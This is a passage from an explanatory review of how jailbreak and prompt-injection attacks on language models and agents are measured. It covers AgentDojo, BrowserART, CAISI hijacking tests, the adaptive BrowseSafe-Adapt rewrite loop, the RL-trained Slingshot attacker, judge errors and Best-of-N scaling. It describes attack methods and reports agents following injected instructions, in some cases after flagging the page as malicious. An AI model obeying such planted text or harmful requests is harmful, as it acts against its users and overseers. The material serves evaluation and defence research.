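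Repeated attempts helped the attacker here too. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added randomness to the models' responses and kept the best of five attempts with the template, the harm score rose from 70.7% to 83.7% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 90.8% for Mistral Large 2. Mistral Large 2 had hardly refused anything, so its gain presumably came from extra chances to do the task well.

They also rewrote some of the tasks so that a text answer would be enough, and compared how often each model refused the two versions.

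| Model | Plain request, as agent | Plain request, in chat | Template, as agent | Template, in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

The models refused less often as agents in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but these percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests that the table covers only 44. If so, the difference on plain requests is only three tasks for each Claude model. The differences with the template are mostly larger, but Andriushchenko and colleagues had adapted the template to agents and tuned it mainly on an AgentHarm task, so it had an advantage in the agent setting.

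BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for agents that operate a web browser, produced a much larger difference. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) paired every browser task with a chat request. For example, the chat request might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser task asks the agent to write that email to a given address. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours in chat and 74% as a browser agent. When humans rewrote the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98%, and an agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63%.

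The browser tasks are more specific than the chat requests, but naming a victim should, if anything, make a model more likely to refuse. The agent software also adds its own instructions and page contents to the model's input, so the experiment doesn't isolate why GPT-4o refused less. BrowserART counts attempts at a behaviour, so its 74% isn't comparable with an AgentHarm score, which depends on how much of the task the agent completes.

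More than half of BrowserART's behaviours (53) are harmful interactions in which each click is usually harmless on its own. Kumar and colleagues give the example of helping someone log in, which is fine once but not when the agent keeps guessing the password to a private account. For these behaviours, the judge reads the agent's account of its thoughts and actions over the whole task.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two later studies with similar results. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the model on its own refused all of them. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied attack success by 1.6 on average, and that success reached roughly 75% when the agent worked on code spread over several files. The models tested in AgentHarm and BrowserART date from 2024 or earlier,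 so their percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

### Injection by a third party

In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker can only plant text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Nasr and colleagues later broke eight defences in this environment. In one banking scenario, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

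AgentDojo's simulated emails, files and web pages contain marked places where a tester can insert an injection. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it needs, which helps the tester choose a place where the agent will look. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The first version had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals in the workspace environment, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking, which makes $240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629$ cases.

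This environment is live because the agent chooses its own tool calls, and each call can change what it reads next. At the end, a program checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo's built-in attacks, however, are fixed. The main one is worded as an important message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. In the first tests, the attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for them. Debenedetti and colleagues stressed that these attacks were generic and expected others to add adaptive ones. A success rate on AgentDojo could therefore come from this 2024 template or from a search for attacks that work on the system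 being tested, and Nasr and colleagues got very different results from the two.

AgentDojo's first results also showed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent, and the rate may rise when the developer upgrades the model. A tester can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task, an option that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes.

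### Published attacks and new ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared AgentDojo's built-in attacks with new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best built-in attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

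The team did not revise the new attacks for the held-out tasks, so they were as fixed there as the old ones. Fitting them to the model beforehand was enough to produce a large improvement. Nasr and colleagues went further and ran a new search for each scenario. A static set can therefore be a strong test of the model it was written for, though CAISI does not report how many attacks the team tried or how long the work took.

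CAISI also repeated the attacks, and the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every goal had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, success within 25 attempts would be almost certain, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

The five goals also differ greatly in the damage they would do. One is to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another is to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that data theft had a low success rate, while getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was easy and serious, since the program could open the way to other attacks. An average that gives every goal the weight $1/n$ hides these differences. Chatbots have this problem too, but it is worse for agents because their actions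 range from trivial to irreversible.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later, much larger test of agents, a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. One failure in so many attempts is weak evidence about risk, but failure rates differed sharply between models and were not consistently higher or lower for the more capable ones. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so stored attacks may be more useful if they were developed against a model that is hard to break.

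### Revising injections from real websites

Researchers wrote most of the injections in earlier benchmarks themselves. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its injections from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept each of these injections word for word and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. Both lead authors and most of the others are affiliated with Perplexity, an AI search company with its own browser agent. The paper also introduces a detector that the team trained, so Perplexity has an interest in showing that agents need one.

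Their October 2026 study includes BrowseSafe-Adapt, which tests what happens when an attacker can revise these injections. It works like this:

1. The program puts the original injection on its page in a sandbox with tools, files, messages and invented private data, and the agent starts on the user's task.
2. A verifier compares the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox with the attacker's goal.
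3. If the attack failed, a critic model reads what the agent did and suggests why.
4. A generator model rewrites the injection or moves it to another part of the page. It can't change the user's task or the rest of the page.
5. The program resets the sandbox and tries again, for up to 64 attempts including the first.

The reset clears the agent's memory, so the attacker searches across sessions. The attacker keeps an archive of earlier attempts, sorted by strategy and by which part of the goal they failed to achieve. It sometimes returns to the original injection and the best candidates so far, to avoid getting stuck on one line of revision.

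Chen and colleagues ran this attack against seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which it succeeded. An answer-only goal requires the agent to tell the user what the attacker wants it to say, while a state-changing goal requires it to change something in the sandbox.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, state-changing goals | Adapted, answer-only goals |
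|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 7.90 | 40.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 28.52 | 81.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 59.45 | 86.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 83.51 | 96.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93.55 | 82.13 | 98.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95.02 | 90.03 | 96.86 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.41 | 91.41 | 97.00 |

The original injections do not reliably show even which agent is safer. They succeeded about four times as often on Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5, but the adapted injections succeeded less than half as often on Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5. Attack success rates on Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 were the same before adaptation and differed by almost 17 percentage points after it.

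All seven agents did better when the attacker needed them to change something. Sonnet 5 failed on 7.90% of the state-changing goals (23 of 291 tasks). Such goals may take more steps, or the models may be more careful about actions than about words. In AgentHarm and BrowserART, models were more willing to take harmful actions than to write harmful text, but those requests came from the user, whom an agent has more reason to obey.

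### Adaptation or repetition?

The original injection was tried once and the adapted attack up to 64 times, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better attacks from the effect of more attempts. Chen and colleagues report no control that repeats the unchanged injection 64 times or rewrites it 64 times without feedback.

Their figures limit how much repetition could explain. For a given average success rate, repeating an attack helps most if every task has the same chance of success. On that assumption, which favors repetition, GPT-5.5's 0.49% would become 27% after 64 independent attempts, and the 0.59% of Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 would become just under a third. The adapted attacks reached 65%, 79% and 95%. The original successes were few, but chance variation in them can't explain differences this large, so changing the injections must have helped against these three agents. For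 Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the adapted attack's 30.66%, so the figures don't rule out repetition as the full explanation.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from feedback. Trying many different wordings could help even if the attacker never saw how the agent responded, as it did in the *CoER* experiment. The description of the set-up also mentions an initial memory and a "transfer bank", so the attacker may have started with more than the original injection.

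Chen and colleagues give more detail on the effect of the budget in a test of their own detector, a small model that checks each page before the agent reads it. If the detector finds an injection, it replaces the page with a notice. The agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Set-up | Success on 1 attempt | Within 8 | Within 64 | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% | 97.85% |
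| With detector | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% | 91.21% |

Most of the successes came in the early attempts. Without the detector, repeating the original injection eight times would have succeeded on at most 28% of tasks, even under the equal-chance assumption, compared with 79% for the adapted attack. An attacker could therefore do far better than the static result with far fewer than 64 attempts.

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker soon found wordings that it missed. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 got past the detector and 14 succeeded even though it had blocked the page. Some of those 14 were attempts to disrupt the user's task, and in those cases blocking the page may itself have helped the attacker.

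Users would often have no reason to suspect an attack. The agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector. A tester who checks only whether the agent completed the task would count those 182 as good results.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models that can spot an injection avoid following it. They asked 15 models to classify pages as safe or malicious, and separately had each model carry out a task on the same pages. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had classified the page as malicious.

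Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. Sonnet 5's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it flagged about 98% of pages with injections, so knowing that it flagged a page barely helps predict whether it will follow the injection there.

The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including an attempted tool call that never ran or a change of tone that only the injection had requested. The models were also told to finish the whole job without pausing for confirmation. This probably explains why Sonnet 5's figure is so much higher than the 2.05% in the adaptive test, where the attacker had to achieve the whole goal.

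Detecting an injection and resisting one are different abilities. In the classification test, the model only has to look for an attack. During a task, it is trying to finish other work, and nobody asks it whether the page is safe. A high detection score on a fixed set of pages therefore doesn't show that an agent will resist the same injections.

### When the attacker is another agent

Agents also receive messages from other agents. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies an attacker, called Slingshot, that has no tools of its own but can talk to an agent that does. That agent, the operator, looks after private data such as bank records, and Slingshot tries to get it to make a tool call it would normally refuse. The attack uses no text planted in the environment. The operator identifies the messages as coming from an outsider, but it has to read them to do its job.

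Nellessen and Kachman adapted AgentDojo so that a program can check whether a forbidden tool call happened. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker, against a 32-billion-parameter model, the operator. The attacker received a reward for success and a smaller one for a coherent strategy, and its reward was reduced when the operator refused or ended the conversation. They gave the attacker no examples of successful attacks.

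Nellessen and Kachman then tested the trained attacker on 41 new tasks, with 100 attempts at each. It succeeded on 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training, when it was only prompted to attack. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 80.4% of tasks, up from 15.0%. The starting rates are low partly because they kept only tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time.

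Slingshot learned to send short, forceful commands, about 70 tokens long, in the style of a system instruction. The researchers had expected it to learn social engineering, in which an attacker gradually wins the operator's trust. They also trained one version that could send up to three messages and another that could send only one. The three-message version's best success rate during training was 77.4%, compared with 73.1% for the one-message version, so the extra messages added little.

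This supports the view that search can matter more than conversation, because the training was a long search whose result fits in one message. But three messages leave little room for the gradual escalation that Crescendo uses, and a larger attacker might have used them better.

The table shows how well the single-message version worked on models it had not trained against. For comparison, it also gives the success rate of an untrained attacker that was given the goal but no instructions about strategy.

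| Operator | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training added about 15 points to the attacker's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising it from 40.7% to the 56.0% that the paper highlights as evidence of transfer. On GPT-5 Nano, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker. As with stored GCG suffixes, an attack that is very effective on one model can do worse on another than a direct request.

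Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, failed more than three times as often as the original. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that the extra training may have weakened its other safeguards. They ran the model without the separate input channel for untrusted data that its defence relies on, a setup they consider typical of real deployments. Slingshot's messages would have bypassed that channel anyway, because they arrive as user messages, which the defence treats as trustworthy.

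## When does a static score overstate the risk?

A static score can also be too high. The judge may count harmless answers as successes, or the tester may have attacked the model without the extra safeguards in the product people use. Either mistake breaks a condition for treating the score as a lower bound. Even a correct score can overstate the danger if the answers are of little use to anyone who wants to cause harm.

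### Mistakes by the judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really are successes for the attacker. The judge flags a real success with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a harmless response with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

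Suppose the prompts succeed 2% of the time, and the judge catches every real success but also flags 5% of the harmless responses. The expected score is $0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.069$, or 6.9%, and about 70% of the reported successes are mistakes. A model that never complied would still score 5%. For a weak model, the same judge would only raise a true rate of 60% to 62%. False positives therefore distort scores most for resistant models, where testers most need to tell 1% from 5%.

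Real judges also miss successes, which lowers the score. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$. For a judge with a 5% false-positive rate that catches 80% of real successes, that rate is 20%. The judge overstates true rates below 20% and understates those above it.

A 5% false-positive rate is realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets, and the best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The accuracy figures for the JailbreakBench judge on the second dataset imply a rate of about 12%. However, that dataset contains no refusals. Flat refusals should be easier to classify than borderline answers, so the false-positive rate may be lower on a model that refuses almost everything.

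A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce scores that aren't comparable, because it may make different kinds of mistake on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models.

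False positives inflate a score much more when each behaviour is attempted repeatedly, because one is enough to count the behaviour as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of responses, independently, a model that never complies will appear broken on about 40% of behaviours after ten attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 50 plain requests. A refusal-phrase rule counted all 50 requests as broken, a model judge counted half, and an informal manual check found about 42%. Repetition did break the model often, but the phrase rule roughly doubled the apparent rate.

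The same paper found an even larger gap for attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% under the phrase rule and 2.7% under the model judge. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for review just translated the request back into English.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), humans checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found that 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages by mistake.) In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that humans confirmed. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

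The paper also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and they did little better than chance. Every response in the sample had already passed one judge, so many were hard cases, and the result doesn't show that judges do this badly on ordinary responses. Requiring several judges to agree may not solve the problem, since on some behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

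A strict judge can also make a score too low. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave the same judging instructions to different models, the reported success rate of I-GCG, a descendant of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%. In their own method, a model reconstructs the request from the response alone, and the response counts as a success if the reconstruction matches the real request. This narrowed the range to 12 points, but the method misses real jailbreaks when the response contains too little to reconstruct the request.

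### Answers that don't help the attacker

A model can comply and still give the attacker nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. They found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, with at least 50 in each. Leading models refuse all of them when asked directly. The prompts are specific enough for a person to check the answers, and someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

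$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A soup recipe rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A reply that agrees enthusiastically but says nothing of substance scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, judging by refusal phrases overstated attack success by an average of 0.48, and the judge from the original PAIR paper overstated it by 0.15. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average. Old scores from phrase matching are therefore much more suspect than scores from the HarmBench classifier, at least on responses like these.

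They then tested whether jailbreaks make models less able to answer. They applied 37 jailbreaks to the forbidden prompts and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

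Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology or maths questions, either through the system prompt or by further training, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

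$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil}-\mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, reached 92% in the worst case, with PAIR on school maths problems. PAIR rewrites the request, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the changed question. Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version that told the attacker to leave the question alone. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced the model's accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax was at most 26%, even though PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, so testers can't adjust published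 scores by a standard amount.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five science benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study encode the request, and stronger Claude models are better at decoding it.

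Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. However, their main tests are multiple choice, which may miss mistakes that would ruin a long procedure. In a preliminary test on an agent task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. By contrast, the AgentHarm template described earlier barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability.

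### A bare model and a guarded product

A tester who reaches a model through a programming interface may bypass the product's system prompt and filters, which can make the product safer than the bare model. But the product can also have tools that make it more dangerous.

Two common filters are an input classifier, which checks the prompt before the user gets an answer, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both are separate from the model's own training to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such a pair at Anthropic. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content about chemical weapons, had a language model generate examples of each, and used these as training data.

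The classifiers cut the success rate of held-out jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ones not used in training, from 86% to under 5%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the system by 23.7%. For these prompts, a score from the model alone would overstate the failure rate of the product with classifiers at least 17-fold. But this test was also static, so an adaptive attacker might do much better.

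In adaptive human testing of an earlier prototype, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None submitted a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a useful product.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports adaptive tests of more practical systems. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system screens every exchange with little compute and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The production system uses a small probe that reads the model's internal activations for the first screening. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least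 half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative cost of safeguards | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large, and the refusal figures are upper limits on how often harmless requests were refused, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. The evidence that the production system is the most robust is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and if discoveries are independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rate per attempt is also not an attack success rate, because testers may send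 thousands of messages while developing one jailbreak that then works repeatedly.

A provider that links a user's requests can also suspend the account after a run of suspicious ones, which limits how long an attacker can keep searching for a prompt that works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful text for judgement often led to suspensions. This shows that enforcement can interrupt large tests, but not how much it reduces successful attacks, since an attacker may open another account.

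### From a success rate to expected harm

An attack success rate is a conditional probability. It estimates how often an attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. Risk also depends on how many people attempt it and on what happens when they succeed. For behaviour $x$, let $N(x)$ be the expected number of attacks in a year, $p(x)$ the probability that each succeeds, and $d(x)$ the average extra damage from a success. The expected harm is

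$$H=\sum_x N(x)\,p(x)\,d(x).$$

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a chatbot swear, 40% of them succeed, and each success does \$10 of damage. The expected harm is \$4,000 a year. If 100 people a year try to steal from a company through its agent, 1% succeed, and each theft costs \$1 million, the expected harm is \$1 million a year, which is 250 times as much despite the much lower success rate. Attack frequency can also depend on the success rate, because people copy methods that work.

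Benchmarks usually weight all prompts equally, which hides such differences. If 99 prompts ask for profanity and one asks for help with a weapon, a model that fails half the profanity prompts scores about 50%, while one that fails only the weapons prompt scores 1%. Some prompts aren't harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts, one of which asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be allowed.

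The formula must also count only damage beyond what the attacker could have done without the model. StrongREJECT deliberately uses questions whose answers are easy to find, so that researchers can publish them safely. A high score on it is good evidence that a model's refusals fail, but weak evidence that the answers would let anyone do something new.

For complex harms, one good answer may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers to most questions, because the novice can't spot mistakes. They illustrate this with a model of a many-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs detailed answers at all of ten steps, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting them all is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The chances probably aren't independent, though, since a jailbreak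 that works on one question often works on related ones.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting compliance, severity and the resources an attack requires separately, because readers can't tell from a single number which of them is responsible for the result. A low attack frequency shouldn't lower the reported success rate, for example, since frequency can change after release while the model stays the same.

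### Why these errors don't cancel out

These errors may lead a typical jailbreak paper to exaggerate its own attack, but the model can still be easy to break. Under StrongREJECT's strict scoring, only two of the 37 jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, but choosing the best jailbreak for each prompt raised the average to 0.95. Taking the highest of many imperfect scores inflates this figure somewhat.

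In the example with the 5% false-positive rate, correcting the judge's mistakes lowers the score from 6.9% to 2%. The corrected score is more accurate for the static prompts, but if an adaptive attacker could break 60% of the behaviours, it is further from that attacker's success rate. If the product has classifiers that limit the same attacker to 1%, even the corrected score is too high. The static score is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which one applies.

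It would also be risky to assume that classifiers will compensate for a model's weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues report that one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, while reducing the strongest model's accuracy by only 2%.

To find out whether a static score overstates or understates a particular system's risk on balance, a tester would need to check the judge on that system's own responses, attack the deployed product adaptively, and estimate how useful and damaging the successful answers are. Judges make different mistakes on different models, some models lose a third of their accuracy when jailbroken while others lose very little, and classifiers usually cover only certain subjects. A correction that is right for one system can therefore be too large, too small or in the wrong direction for another.

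## Can static scores be extrapolated to more attempts, other models or later attacks?

Most static benchmarks send each prompt once. If an attacker repeats the same attack, a tester can predict the effect of a thousand attempts fairly well from about a hundred. Predicting how models will compare under a different attack is harder, and none of the methods below can predict the success of an attack not yet invented.

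### From one attempt to many

By the earlier formula, an attack with a fixed success probability $p$ works at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, since all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Each of the $n$ behaviours in a benchmark has its own $p$, so the expected success rate for the whole benchmark is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

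A benchmark with one attempt per behaviour measures only the average of the $p_i$, which isn't enough to calculate this sum. The table shows three invented systems, each with an average of 1%.

| How $p$ varies across behaviours | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every behaviour | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Close to zero for most, higher for a few | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
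| 100% for one behaviour in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9.)

A tester can distinguish these systems by sending each prompt twice. The first system fails both times on only one behaviour in 10,000, while in the last system every behaviour that fails once fails again. With more repetitions, the tester can estimate the whole distribution of $p$. Readers can't do this from the published average alone, because it requires the number of successes for each behaviour.

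### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker keeps sending new versions of a harmful request, with some letters scrambled, capitals changed at random and a little noise added, until one works. Refusals don't affect how later versions are written. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unmodified requests sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 versions and on 78% with 10,000. The researchers checked the flagged responses by hand and counted a partial answer as a success if it gave relevant information. Running 100 versions of the requests against GPT-4o cost \$9 and succeeded on about half of the requests.

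Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law for many models:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}.$$

When most behaviours are broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. If $b$ is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves that share.

They then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were good for models with lower final success rates but consistently too low for models with higher ones.

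It isn't obvious why a power law should appear at all. For any single behaviour, the chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do follow the exponential. The power law comes from averaging over requests, some of which have a very small $p$. Suppose the density of $p$ near zero is roughly $Cp^{b-1}$. For large $k$, the share of behaviours still unbroken is then

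$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}k \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant for any given $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the attempts implies this kind of density near zero. The hardest behaviours therefore determine how risk grows at large budgets, and a benchmark that tries each behaviour once gives almost no information about them.

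Success against Llama 3 8B was an exception. It rose faster than a power law because the attack broke every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the rise.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

A behaviour that an attacker fails to elicit in 100 attempts can still be likely to appear in 1,000. If the true success rate is 0.5% per attempt, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail, but a more than 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds. The simplest forecast puts the success rate measured over the 100 attempts, $p$, into $1-(1-p)^k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts being forecast. If the measured rate is zero, the forecast is also zero, however large $k$ is.

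Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts for all the behaviours together. The fit uses the easier behaviours to estimate how many of the unbroken ones have a small but positive $p$. Their forecast for $N$ attempts, from $n$ attempts per behaviour, is

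$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the fit and is smaller when more behaviours have a $p$ near zero. If 100 attempts break 70% of behaviours and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.3\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 88%.

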